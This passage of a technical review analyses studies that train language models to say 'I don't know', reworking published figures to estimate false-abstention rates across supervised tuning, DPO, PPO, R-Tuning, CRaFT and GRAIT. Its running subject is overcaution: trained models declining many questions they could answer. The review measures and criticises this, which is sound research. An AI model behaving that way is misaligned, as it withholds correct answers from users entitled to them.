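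Part of that loss came from the labels. A model that learned them perfectly would have answered only the 45.05% of questions labelled known, for a net loss of 25%. The loss with supervised training was more than twice this, and the loss with DPO was about ten points above it.

The prompt alone, which told the model to reply only with "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, also lowered correct answers, to 37.36%. DPO recovered just two points of that loss, but it also led the model to abstain on many more of the unknown questions. Relabelling did no better than ordinary supervised training at preserving correct answers, even though its training data included the looser labels.

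### False abstentions on known questions

Cheng and colleagues report that the supervised version answered 28.57% of all questions correctly and 6.00% wrongly, abstained justifiably on 46.19%, and abstained on 19.24% that were labelled known. Since 45.05% of all questions were labelled known, the false-abstention rate was 43%.

Comparing 28.57% with 45.05% would give a smaller loss, of 37%. The researchers treat 45.05% as an upper bound on correct answers, but the 28.57% includes correct answers to questions labelled unknown. The known questions that the supervised model attempted make up 25.81% of the test set, but it answered 28.57% correctly. At least 2.76% of the test set must therefore be "unknown" questions that it answered correctly, and these offset some of the false abstentions in the comparison.

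For DPO, the results table combines false abstentions and wrong answers into one figure, 22.11% of all questions, or about 2,501. The chart appears to divide them into 1,132 false abstentions and 1,369 wrong answers, which makes the false-abstention rate 22%. If the two counts were reversed, the rate would be 27%, still far below the supervised version's 43%.

The false-abstention rates for the other versions can only be estimated from the published totals. The estimates assume that each version answers correctly whenever it attempts a known question, and that it gets 32% of the unknown questions it attempts right, which is the supervised version's rate under the first assumption. Using 25% or 40% instead of 32% changes the estimates by a few percentage points.

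| Version | Abstained on unknown questions | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 54% | about 35% (estimate) |
| Supervised | 84% | 43% |
| DPO | 70% | 22% |
| Best-of-10 | 74% | about 25% (estimate) |
| PPO | 74% | about 30% (estimate) |
| Relabelling | 88% | about 44% (estimate) |

The same method gives 24% for DPO, which is consistent with the chart. The three versions trained on comparisons have the lowest rates, and they also abstain less on unknown questions than the two supervised versions.

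### Better judgement or more answering

DPO's lower rate could mean that the model became better at recognizing what it knew, or only that it became more willing to answer. Its truthful rate was 3.1 points higher than the supervised version's, which suggests better judgement. But that measure counts a justified abstention the same as a correct answer, so a change in willingness to answer can also raise it.

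A rough calculation separates the two effects. Suppose the model abstains when its confidence falls below a cut-off, and its confidence on known and unknown questions follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The supervised version's abstention rates, 43% on known questions and 84% on unknown ones, determine how far apart the curves are. If it kept the same curves but lowered its cut-off until it abstained on 70% of unknown questions, as the DPO version did, it would still abstain on about 26% of known ones.

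DPO's actual rate was 22%. On this estimate, about four fifths of the improvement came from answering more and the rest from better judgement. If the chart's two counts were swapped, there would be no improvement in judgement. The calculation assumes that confidence follows bell curves, which may not be true, so it can't establish a small gain in judgement. It does show that answering more could explain most of the drop from 43% to 22%.

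By the chart's counts, DPO answered 51% of the test questions with a risk of 24%, while the supervised version answered 35% with a risk of 17%. For every 100 test questions, DPO gave about 11 more correct answers and 6 more wrong ones. A user would have to consider a wrong answer about three times as bad as an abstention to prefer the supervised model.

DPO had the lower truthful rate on Natural Questions, a test set from outside the models' training data. Only 24.65% of its 3,610 questions counted as known to the model by the ten-in-ten standard.

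| Version | Correct answers | Justified abstentions | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 19.75 | 41.72 | 61.47 |
| Supervised | 15.93 | 53.99 | 69.92 |
| DPO | 20.91 | 45.60 | 66.51 |
| Best-of-10 | 20.55 | 47.40 | 67.95 |
| PPO | 23.13 | 42.08 | 65.21 |
| Relabelling | 15.40 | 56.90 | 72.30 |

The DPO model's rate of correct answers was 5.0 points higher than the supervised version's, but its rate of justified abstentions was 8.4 points lower. Its rate of wrong answers was therefore at least 3.4 points higher, unless it also abstained on more questions it could have answered, which is unlikely. Cheng and colleagues attribute the preference-trained models' lower truthful rates to their greater tendency to answer.

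The difference in the share of known questions is enough to explain why the results differ between the two test sets. On TriviaQA, DPO cut abstention by about 20 points on known questions and 14 points on unknown ones. Nearly half of the questions were known, so the answers gained outnumbered the justified abstentions lost. Three quarters of Natural Questions were unknown, so the same behavior there would gain about 5 answers per 100 questions and lose about 10 justified abstentions. The truthful rate would fall even with no change in the model's ability to tell known questions from unknown ones.

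A third test used 8,857 questions about invented entities from the ALCUNA benchmark. The supervised version abstained on 98.01% of them and DPO on 98.08%, so DPO's greater willingness to answer did not extend to these questions. PPO abstained on 92.66%, barely more than the 91.67% with the prompt alone.

### The knowledge threshold

The supervised version's false-abstention rate was 43%, compared with the 10% that Yang and colleagues found for Absolute, their simplest method. Yang and colleagues counted a question as known if the model got at least one of ten attempts right, while the other study required all ten. About a quarter of Absolute's training questions had a refusal as the target, whereas the ten-in-ten standard labelled more than half of the test questions unknown.

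Such a strict standard also makes the labels erratic. A question that the model gets right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of producing ten correct answers in a row. Two questions that the model answers equally accurately can therefore receive opposite labels, and a single grading mistake can change a label from known to unknown. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) instead builds training data from the model's internal beliefs to reduce both excessive abstention and wrong answers.

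Different definitions of a false abstention cannot explain the gap between 43% and 10%. Yang and colleagues divide false abstentions by all the questions the base model got right in one attempt, including many it knew less securely. Cheng and colleagues' supervised model attempted only 34.57% of the test questions, while the base model answered about 60% correctly. Even if the base model got all the attempted questions right, the supervised model must have abstained on another 26% of the test set that the base model answered correctly. By Yang and colleagues' definition, its false abstention rate is therefore at least 43%, which matches the earlier figure by coincidence.

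Yang and colleagues trained the same 7B model with Confidence-Verb, which uses the one-in-ten labels, and its false-abstention rate was 11%, so model size does not explain the gap either. The studies also differed in their prompts, amount of training and target wording, so the threshold may not account for the whole gap.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the supervised training with labels set at different thresholds. As the threshold rose, the model gave fewer correct answers and more justified abstentions. The truthful rate also rose, which they interpret as strict labels helping the model tell which questions it can answer. But if the test labels change with the threshold, a stricter threshold also counts more abstentions as justified, so a higher truthful rate is weak evidence of better judgement.

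*Rejection Improves Reliability* used PPO to train the 7B model, with a reward model that was trained to prefer a refusal to a wrong answer only when every sampled answer was wrong. When all the samples were correct, the reward model was trained to prefer an answer to a refusal, and when only some were correct, it was trained to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. On TriviaQA, correct answers fell from 58.9% to 50.1%, a net loss of 15%, compared with 41% for the PPO version trained on ten-in-ten labels. But the model gave wrong answers to 18.1% of the questions, while the estimates above imply about 10% for the version trained on the stricter ten-in-ten labels.

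Only part of the 15% comes from learning to abstain. The same study ran PPO with a reward model trained only on general preferences for helpful responses, and correct answers still fell to 51.7%. Adding the comparisons with refusals lowered correct answers by only another 1.6 points and cut wrong answers from 36.7% to 18.1%.

*Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures on the threshold. It uses the same 7B model and a training method with two thresholds. For questions above the upper threshold, the method reinforces the model's correct answer and discourages "I don't know" and wrong answers. For questions below the lower threshold, it reinforces "I don't know". Questions in between count as uncertain knowledge, and the model learns to answer them correctly. Training combines a supervised loss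 with a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss makes the model's internal representation of a question and its reference response more similar to that of a good response and less similar to that of a bad one.

The researchers varied the lower threshold, below which the model should abstain. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Lower threshold | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: justified abstentions | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: justified abstentions |
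|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.7 | 34.5 | 29.8 | 32.4 |
| 0.7 | 37.3 | 40.9 | 21.8 | 45.4 |
| 0.9 | 15.7 | 57.9 | 13.5 | 50.3 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removed almost two thirds of the correct answers on TriviaQA. The truthful rate peaked at 0.7 on both test sets, so this method does not show the steady improvement that Cheng and colleagues saw with stricter labels.

The direction of the effect is clearer than its exact size. At 0.9, justified abstentions make up more of the TriviaQA test set than the 54.95% that Cheng and colleagues labelled unknown, so the two studies cannot have used the same labels and counting rules throughout. Their results for the untrained model with a prompt still agree almost exactly.

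To find which questions mattered most, Li and colleagues also applied the contrastive loss to one group of questions at a time. With only the confidently known questions, the model answered 28.7% of TriviaQA correctly, about the same as the 28.0% it reached with ordinary supervised training. With only the uncertain questions, it answered 36.5% correctly, close to the 37.3% it reached with all three groups. Most of the recovered answers thus depended on teaching the model to attempt questions it sometimes got wrong.

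### Model size and borrowed labels

Cheng and colleagues repeated the supervised training on the two larger Llama 2 Chat models, relabelling the questions for each. They also trained the 7B model on labels made for two other models of similar size, Mistral 7B Instruct and Baichuan2 7B Chat.

| Model and labels | Correct answers | Justified abstentions | False abstentions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
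| Llama 2 7B, own labels | 28.57 | 46.19 | 19.24 | 6.00 |
| Llama 2 13B, own labels | 33.92 | 41.43 | 17.45 | 7.20 |
| Llama 2 70B, own labels | 57.78 | 22.68 | 10.78 | 8.66 |
| Llama 2 7B, Mistral's labels | 18.35 | 50.65 | 27.68 | 3.31 |
| Llama 2 7B, Baichuan2's labels | 8.85 | 53.07 | 36.37 | 1.71 |

These are percentages of all test questions, and larger models know more of the answers, so the figures don't directly compare how often each model declined questions it could have answered. Dividing false abstentions by the sum of false abstentions and correct answers roughly estimates that rate. The estimate is 40% for the 7B model, a little below the true 43%. It is 34% for the 13B model and 16% for the 70B model.

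The large drop at 70B is partly due to how the researchers chose the final model. For the 7B model, they kept the version that performed best on the validation questions. At 70B, the version with the lowest validation loss tended to refuse many questions it could have answered, so they used the version from the end of the tenth pass through the training data. They suspect that Meta's earlier alignment training of the 70B model caused these refusals. The difference between the 7B and 70B results therefore reflects both model size and the choice of a less cautious version at 70B.

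Training the 7B Llama model on other models' labels had the opposite effect, raising its false-abstention rate. Of the questions it knew (45.05% of the total), it refused 61% when trained on Mistral's labels and 81% when trained on Baichuan2's. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model needs labels based on its own knowledge.

They also point out that the borrowed datasets contained many more "I don't know" targets, which could by itself make the model abstain more. Only an experiment that kept the proportion of refusals constant could separate this effect from the harm done by mismatched labels. Even so, the result is a reason not to reuse an "I don't know" dataset for a different model without checking how much of it that model can answer.

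### Other comparisons on the same model

Later work supports part of the case for preference training, but the effect varies with the model, the labels and the test. Xie and colleagues used a much looser threshold than ten in ten, and their supervised models had false-abstention rates of only 10% to 20%. DPO therefore had much less excess caution to correct, which may be why it helped in the ten-in-ten study but made no consistent difference in theirs.

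Li and colleagues reran the supervised recipe on Llama 2 7B as a baseline for their contrastive method. On TriviaQA, their model answered 28.0% of questions correctly, close to the original's 28.57%. On Natural Questions, which was unfamiliar to both models after training on trivia, theirs was much less cautious. It gave 32.8% correct answers and 27.5% justified abstentions, compared with the original's 15.93% and 53.99%. They trained for two passes instead of up to ten, at half the learning rate, which may have contributed to the difference.

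Their contrastive method resembles the preference methods because it also learns from a better and a worse response. The table shows its effect on correct answers for two base models.

| Model and test | Correct answers, supervised | Correct answers, contrastive | Truthful rate, supervised | Truthful rate, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 28.0 | 37.3 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 32.8 | 21.8 | 60.3 | 67.2 |
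| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 31.4 | 24.4 | 72.2 | 73.5 |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 4.8 | 9.3 | 70.2 | 77.0 |

The truthful rate rose in all four cases, but correct answers rose in only two. In the other two, correct answers fell and justified abstentions rose by more. A reader who saw only the truthful rate could conclude that excessive caution fell in all four. The comparison also changes the target behavior along with the training method, because the contrastive method teaches the model to answer uncertain questions that the supervised baseline may label unknown.

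*Rejection Improves Reliability* compared PPO with supervised training by training Llama 2 7B on arithmetic and testing it on arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The answer rate is the share of all questions answered correctly divided by the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

| Version | Arithmetic: correct | Arithmetic: answer rate | GSM8K: correct | GSM8K: answer rate |
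|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with cautious prompt | 24.1 | 55 | 10.4 | 46 |
| Supervised | 52.4 | 90 | 4.7 | 20 |
| PPO | 31.9 | 44 | 17.0 | 57 |

On arithmetic, the supervised model answered far more questions than the PPO model and got more of them right, the reverse of the TriviaQA result. Its targets included correct answers to every problem that the base model had solved at least once, so training probably improved its arithmetic as well as its choice of when to answer. It still gave wrong answers to 38% of the problems, compared with 12% for PPO.

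On the word problems, the supervised model declined about four questions in five, which the researchers call overly conservative. But PPO had an advantage because its training included GSM8K questions, without reference answers, and comparisons based on how consistently the model answered them, while the supervised model had trained only on arithmetic. The supervised result is evidence that abstention learned on one task can generalize poorly to another, but the test does not show that PPO would have avoided this with the same training data.

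*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) compared supervised training with three preference methods on three models that answer questions about images. Supervised training and ORPO, which combines a supervised loss with a preference loss, raised refusal to between 84% and 95% in one test condition. DPO reached 89% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only 40% and 31% on the 2B and 8B versions of InternVL3. SimPO, the third preference method, changed behavior comparatively little.

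These refusal rates come from a visual task, so they are not comparable with the false-abstention rates from TriviaQA. The researchers detected no false refusals on a separate control set of ordinary questions. The effect of preference training on willingness to answer varied by model. DPO left one model almost as ready to refuse as supervised training did, and the other two much less ready.

The study also found many responses that both refused and answered the question. They made up up to 31% of responses for the smaller InternVL3 model after supervised training, 33% after ORPO, and 24% for Qwen after DPO. Cheng and colleagues' grading program counts any response containing the stock refusal as an abstention, so it would count a mixed response as one even if it included the correct answer.

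## Supervised tuning measured by totals over a test set

Many studies of supervised abstention training report how often the trained model is right or wrong over a whole test set, or only how accurate it is when it answers. They do not compare responses question by question, and few publish enough figures to calculate the false-abstention rate.

### R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) named this kind of training "refusal-aware instruction tuning" in *R-Tuning*. They asked a pretrained model each training question once and checked its answer against the reference. In their main version, every training example keeps the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The trained model therefore answers every question and then adds one of these two phrases.

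A second version, R-Tuning-R, replaces the answer to each question the model got wrong with one of 16 stock phrases, such as "The answer is unknown". Only this version makes the model abstain.

The paper uses two measures. The first is accuracy on the questions the model answers, which a model can raise by answering very few. The second is average precision. To calculate it, the researchers rank a model's answers from most to least confident. At each correct answer, they take the share of answers up to that point that are correct, and then they average those shares. A model scores 100% if all its correct answers rank above all its wrong ones.

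Average precision depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. If the model became less confident about everything by the same amount, it would call itself unsure far more often, but its score would not change. Average precision also doesn't compare the tuned model with the base model. Neither measure can therefore detect false abstention.

However, an appendix on R-Tuning-R gives the share of questions the trained model attempted, along with the base model's accuracy on those questions and on the whole test. These are enough to calculate the rate:

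false-abstention rate = 1 − (answer rate × base accuracy on attempted questions) / base accuracy on all questions

For example, after training, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model attempted 44.00% of the questions in one test. The base model had answered 78.51% of those questions correctly, which is 34.5% of the whole test. Since the base model answered 41.53% of the whole test correctly, the trained model attempted 83% of the questions the base model got right and falsely abstained on the other 17%.

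The table applies this to all the published results, which come from three pretrained models released in 2023 without chat tuning. ParaRel contains short factual questions, such as which country a politician is a citizen of. The researchers trained on about half of each test's subject areas and held back the rest as new topics. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Model | Answer rate | Accuracy when answering | False-abstention rate | Abstentions where base model was wrong |
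|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained topics | OpenLLaMA 3B | 45 | 83 | 12 | 80 |
| | LLaMA 7B | 44 | 86 | 16 | 80 |
| | LLaMA 13B | 44 | 87 | 17 | 84 |
| ParaRel, new topics | OpenLLaMA 3B | 41 | 44 | 37 | 69 |
| | LLaMA 7B | 28 | 70 | 49 | 84 |
| | LLaMA 13B | 30 | 76 | 40 | 86 |
| MMLU, trained topics | OpenLLaMA 3B | 6 | 22 | 95 | 94 |
| | LLaMA 7B | 10 | 46 | 85 | 92 |
| | LLaMA 13B | 43 | 57 | 43 | 68 |
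| MMLU, new topics | OpenLLaMA 3B | 2 | 25 | 97 | 98 |
| | LLaMA 7B | 13 | 56 | 82 | 89 |
| | LLaMA 13B | 48 | 67 | 37 | 65 |

On familiar ParaRel topics, the false-abstention rates of 12% to 17% resemble those that Yang and colleagues measured directly. On new topics, they were two to three times as high. Between familiar and new topics, the 7B model's abstention rate on questions the base model had got wrong rose slightly, from 80% to 84%, while its false-abstention rate rose from 16% to 49%. These figures suggest that the tendency to abstain carries over much better than the ability to judge when to abstain, although the paper describes refusal as a "meta-skill" that carries over to other tasks.

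Accuracy on answered questions can be misleading, as the MMLU rows show. On new topics, the 7B model attempted only 13% of the questions and got 56% of those right, so it answered 7% of the test correctly. A model with ordinary fine-tuning answered every question and got 39% right.

The very high false-abstention rates on MMLU may partly reflect questions the base models got right by guessing, though. OpenLLaMA 3B's base accuracy was 21% to 25%, no better than chance, so almost none of its correct answers reflected knowledge. For the 13B model, blind guessing could account for 47% of the correct answers on the trained topics and 37% on the new ones.

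### The CRaFT experiments

In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) try to reduce what they call over-refusal, citing Cheng and colleagues' results as evidence of the problem.

They blame two kinds of conflict in the training data. In a static conflict, two questions look nearly the same to the model, but the target for one is an ordinary answer and the target for the other is "I don't know". In a dynamic conflict, a target goes out of date because fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer. The model may become able to answer a question whose target is still "I don't know".

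CRaFT selects training examples to avoid both problems. It first trains a copy of the model briefly on questions the model already answers correctly and confidently, a step called rehearsal training. If the copy does better on an unknown question than the original did, CRaFT drops that question, because its label might soon be wrong. It then picks the remaining known questions with the most certain responses and the remaining unknown questions with the least certain ones. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity among ten sampled answers. For multiple choice, it depends on how strongly the model favors one option over the others.

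The researchers compared CRaFT with selection by correctness alone, which follows R-Tuning's replacement method, and with ordinary fine-tuning, which keeps the reference answer for a random set of questions. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct on 5,000 MMLU questions or 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They also tested the MMLU-trained models on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science exam, and the TriviaQA-trained models on Natural Questions.

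Both abstention methods used four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary one. A random sample would have had roughly equal numbers of each, since Llama 3 gave correct answers less than half the time on 48% of the available TriviaQA questions. The study did not vary the ratio, so its results don't show how much of the caution came from it.

The table gives correct and wrong answers as percentages of all questions. The remainder are abstentions.

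| Model and test | Base model | Prompt only | Ordinary fine-tuning | Correctness-based | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MMLU | 45.6 / 52.8 | 36.4 / 38.9 | 46.9 / 53.1 | 44.5 / 39.6 | 43.9 / 36.4 |
| Llama 2, ARC | 53.9 / 46.0 | 44.4 / 35.7 | 54.5 / 45.5 | 55.8 / 38.1 | 54.7 / 35.9 |
| Llama 2, TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 | 37.0 / 21.7 | 48.6 / 44.5 | 41.3 / 18.3 | 38.5 / 12.9 |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 29.3 / 70.7 | 20.8 / 38.6 | 18.3 / 50.2 | 16.2 / 27.6 | 15.8 / 22.4 |
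| Llama 3, MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 50.0 / 17.0 | 69.5 / 30.5 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 |
| Llama 3, ARC | 80.6 / 19.5 | 65.3 / 14.4 | 80.3 / 19.7 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 |
| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 53.9 / 20.8 | 55.0 / 38.1 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 |
| Llama 3, Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 31.1 / 38.6 | 21.0 / 48.5 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

### The cost of ordinary fine-tuning

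Correctness-based tuning lowered Llama 3's correct answers on TriviaQA from 66.8% to 45.4%, a drop of 21.4 points. False abstention doesn't explain all of that drop, because ordinary fine-tuning, which has no "I don't know" targets, also lowered correct answers, to 55.0%. More than half of the drop therefore occurs without any abstention training.

On Natural Questions, an even larger share of the drop in correct answers appears with ordinary fine-tuning alone, about five sixths for both Llama 3 and Llama 2. Llama 3 fell from 40.3% correct to 21.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 17.2% with correctness-based tuning. On MMLU, however, ordinary fine-tuning slightly increased correct answers.

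The ordinary fine-tuned models sometimes abstained, because the test prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. Llama 3 abstained on 6.9% of TriviaQA questions after ordinary fine-tuning. Even if all of those abstentions were false, at least 4.9 of the 11.8 points it lost must have turned into wrong answers.

On Natural Questions, Llama 3 given the same prompt abstained on about 30% of the questions both before and after fine-tuning on trivia. But fine-tuning made its answers worse, with right answers falling by 10 percentage points and wrong answers rising by 10.

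The abstention-trained models did not necessarily have the same losses. Ordinary fine-tuning used 10,000 random questions, including many the model could not answer, while correctness-based tuning used about 2,000 ordinary answers, all to questions the model could already answer. Correctness-based tuning may therefore have damaged the model's answers less, but the totals don't separate that damage from false abstention.

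### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

In the CRaFT paper, Zhu and colleagues argue that a good measure should combine helpfulness and reliability in one number. Their Truthful Helpfulness Score treats each model as a point on a graph, with its correct rate on one axis and its wrong rate on the other. It then uses a cross product to measure the area between the line from the origin to the trained model and the line from the origin to the base model.

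Let c₀ and w₀ be the base model's correct and wrong rates, and c and w the trained model's. The cross product is c × w₀ − w × c₀. For a perfect model, with c = 1 and w = 0, it would be w₀. The score is the first quantity divided by the second, which simplifies to:

score = c − w × (c₀ / w₀)

On MMLU, the untrained Llama 3 gave 66.8% correct and 33.1% wrong answers, a ratio of 2.02. CRaFT's score is therefore 53.3 − 9.6 × 2.02 = 33.9, and the score for correctness-based tuning is 63.9 − 21.6 × 2.02 = 20.3. The published scores are 34.0 and 20.4, and the differences are due to rounding.

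The base model scores zero, and so does a model that always abstains. A model that abstains at random also scores zero, because it loses right and wrong answers in the same proportion. A positive score therefore shows that the model has some ability to choose which questions to refuse, provided that training has not changed the answers themselves.

The connection to false abstention is clearest in that simple case. Suppose training only turns some answers into abstentions. If f is the false-abstention rate and p is the share of the base model's wrong answers that become abstentions, then c = c₀(1 − f) and w = w₀(1 − p), and the score becomes:

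score = c₀ × (p − f)

The score depends only on the difference between p and f, so, like Yang and colleagues' honesty score, it doesn't show the trade-off between them. A higher score can mean fewer false abstentions, or more of them if justified abstentions increased even more.

One of the paper's examples compares two invented models trained from a base model that got 50 of 100 questions right. Both give 30 right answers, but the first gives 20 wrong answers and scores 10, while the second gives 15 wrong answers and scores 15. However, the second model falsely abstains on 15 of the 50 questions the base model got right (30%), compared with 10 (20%) for the first. The researchers consider the second model better, which is reasonable for a user who cares only about the totals.

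The ratio c₀ / w₀ also determines how many right answers one wrong answer cancels. With Llama 3, that number is 4.1 on ARC but only 0.7 on Natural Questions. It depends on the base model's accuracy, not on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If right and wrong answers on MMLU had equal weight, CRaFT's lead over correctness-based tuning would shrink from 13.6 points to 1.4.

Damage from fine-tuning also lowers the score. On Natural Questions, Llama 3 chose its abstentions better than chance after correctness-based tuning, but it had also forgotten or garbled many answers, so it scored −0.1, no better than a model abstaining at random. The same responses would score about 6 if measured against the ordinary fine-tuned model instead of the base model.

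### Whether CRaFT reduces false abstention

Models gave fewer correct answers after CRaFT than after correctness-based tuning in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is Llama 3 on Natural Questions, where both right and wrong answers rose by about two points. The CRaFT paper reports that its method alleviates over-refusal, but one would expect that to increase the number of correct answers.

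The score improved because, after weighting, wrong answers fell by more than correct ones. For Llama 3 on MMLU, CRaFT reduced correct answers by 10.6 points and wrong answers by 12.0 points, while abstentions rose from 14.5% to 37.1%. Random abstention would have lost many more correct answers for each wrong one removed, but the model is clearly more cautious.

For Llama 3 on TriviaQA, the totals are consistent with a false-abstention rate of 12% to 62% after correctness-based tuning and 19% to 68% after CRaFT. Wrong answers fell along with correct ones under CRaFT, so it is much more likely that the lost correct answers became abstentions. But because the ranges overlap, CRaFT may still have reduced false abstention while making the model forget more.

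CRaFT has two parts, and the researchers tested each separately. The table shows the effect on correct answers.

| Model and test | Correctness only | With certainty | With the filter for changing knowledge | Both (CRaFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MMLU | 44.5 | 39.7 | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Llama 2, ARC | 55.8 | 51.4 | 52.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 2, TriviaQA | 41.3 | 45.2 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 16.2 | 21.2 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
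| Llama 3, MMLU | 63.9 | 57.5 | 62.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3, ARC | 79.4 | 75.8 | 78.2 | 74.1 |
| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 45.4 | 49.1 | 43.0 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3, Natural Questions | 17.2 | 22.3 | 15.8 | 19.0 |

Selecting by certainty increased correct answers on all four open-question tests but reduced them on all four multiple-choice tests. Wrong answers also rose on the open questions, so the models were refusing fewer of them. Filtering out questions that the model was learning to answer, which should have resolved dynamic conflict, reduced correct answers in all eight comparisons.

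### Evidence for static and dynamic conflict

As evidence for static conflict, the CRaFT paper plots the model's internal representations of the training questions and finds known and unknown ones thoroughly mixed. It also counts how many unknown questions have a cosine similarity above 0.97 with at least one known question (identical directions score 1). Selecting training questions by certainty as well as correctness makes such pairs rarer.

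This shows that similar questions get opposite targets, but it doesn't show that the model abstains more as a result. The paper adds a mathematical argument that correctness can jump between similar questions, whereas certainty changes smoothly. The argument is weak because the probability of the right option also changes smoothly with the representation, and the jump comes from the cut-off that turns that probability into a label.

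*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with CRaFT, tested this more directly. It kept the "I don't know" examples the same and changed which known questions appeared beside them. Llama 3 abstained on 43% of MMLU when those known questions were the ones it answered most reliably, 18% when they were chosen at random, and 11% when they were the ones it answered least reliably, which should be hardest to tell from unknown questions.

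So the data with the most potential for conflict produced the least abstention. The GRAIT paper concludes that conflict weakens a model's ability to learn to refuse, which is nearly the opposite of CRaFT's explanation. A simpler reading is that borderline examples teach a model when to refuse. If the borderline questions in the training data are paired with answers, the model keeps attempting such questions. Li and colleagues' experiments with uncertain questions also suggest this.

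The CRaFT paper's main evidence for dynamic conflict is that rehearsal training raised Llama 3's correctness on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had been below 0.5. On TriviaQA, the same amount of rehearsal raised it on only 12% of such questions. Part of this gap comes from how correctness is measured. On MMLU it is the probability of the right option, so any increase counts as an improvement, while on TriviaQA it is the share of ten sampled answers that are right, so it rises only when at least one more answer is right.

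An improvement also doesn't mean that the model now knows the answer. Of the MMLU questions on which it started with a probability of 0.5 or above, only 13% improved. Low probabilities mostly went up and high ones mostly did not, which could happen if training just made the model less sure of its choices. The paper does not report how many questions went from unknown to known, so it is unclear how many labels went out of date.

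### Choosing and weighting examples by their gradients

GRAIT chooses its "I don't know" examples by their gradients. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights. The method selects the examples whose gradients best match the average gradient for all unknown questions, since these should teach abstention most efficiently. It then gives more weight to examples that push the model towards abstaining on unknown questions but not on known ones.

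The researchers again used four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary one, but trained with LoRA throughout. LoRA freezes the model's own weights and trains small added modules. The CRaFT study had used LoRA only for multiple-choice questions and had retrained every weight for TriviaQA.

The same tuning recipe can look harmless or very damaging depending on how researchers update the weights. On TriviaQA, correctness-based tuning lowered Llama 2's correct answers from 54.0% to 41.3% with full retraining, but only to 52.2% with LoRA. Llama 3's fell from 66.8% to 45.4% with full retraining and to 56.6% with LoRA. The LoRA versions abstained on 12% to 15% of questions, compared with about 40% for the fully retrained versions, and gave roughly twice as many wrong answers.

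The LoRA results also reduce the uncertainty about ordinary fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, Llama 3's correct answers on TriviaQA fell from 66.8% to 60.0%. The other 40.0% were all wrong answers, so none of the drop came from abstention.

The table compares GRAIT with correctness-based tuning, again as correct and wrong answers.

| Model and test | Correctness-based | GRAIT without weighting | GRAIT |
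|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MMLU | 44.5 / 39.6 | 42.8 / 26.5 | 43.5 / 27.1 |
| Llama 2, ARC | 55.8 / 38.1 | 54.1 / 26.7 | 55.2 / 26.5 |
| Llama 2, TriviaQA | 52.2 / 35.9 | 41.9 / 18.1 | 43.6 / 18.4 |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 22.6 / 60.9 | 20.1 / 48.3 | 20.8 / 49.7 |
| Llama 3, MMLU | 63.9 / 21.6 | 49.6 / 7.0 | 50.4 / 6.9 |
| Llama 3, ARC | 79.4 / 16.2 | 69.1 / 8.6 | 70.2 / 8.7 |
| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 56.6 / 28.3 | 54.3 / 18.3 | 55.3 / 18.3 |
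| Llama 3, Natural Questions | 25.1 / 74.9 | 21.6 / 39.1 | 21.9 / 38.8 |

GRAIT gave fewer correct answers than correctness-based tuning in all eight comparisons. The tradeoff was sometimes very good, as on TriviaQA with Llama 3, where wrong answers fell by 10 points and correct answers by 1.3. In other comparisons, correct answers fell further, such as by 13.5 points on MMLU.

The weighting step seems to reduce false abstention. It increased correct answers in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.7 points, and wrong answers hardly changed except for Llama 2 on Natural Questions. The gains are small, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in every comparison.

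CRaFT also did better than correctness-based tuning under LoRA, giving more correct answers on three of the four open-question tests. On TriviaQA with Llama 3, it gave slightly fewer wrong answers too. The Natural Questions figures may be unreliable, because they imply that Llama 3 never abstained after correctness-based tuning, and the rates for one variant of GRAIT add up to 100.6%.

In the GRAIT paper, Zhu and colleagues conclude that over-refusal can be reduced but not eliminated. They estimated how strongly each "I don't know" example would push the model to abstain on unknown questions and on known ones. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.886, so the examples that best teach justified abstention are mostly the ones that best teach false abstention. This makes it hard to select examples that teach one without the other.

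### Rewriting a small part of ordinary training data

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, searched general instruction data, most of which has nothing to do with abstention, for the examples that affect it. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if a given training example counted slightly more. From 64,000 examples, they then took the 1,600 with the most positive or most negative estimated effect and retrained four small models dating from 2024 to 2026.

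Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had no reliable effect, but replacing their responses with statements of ignorance did, even though this changed only 2.5% of the data. Many of the selected examples were questions with no proper answer, such as a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland.

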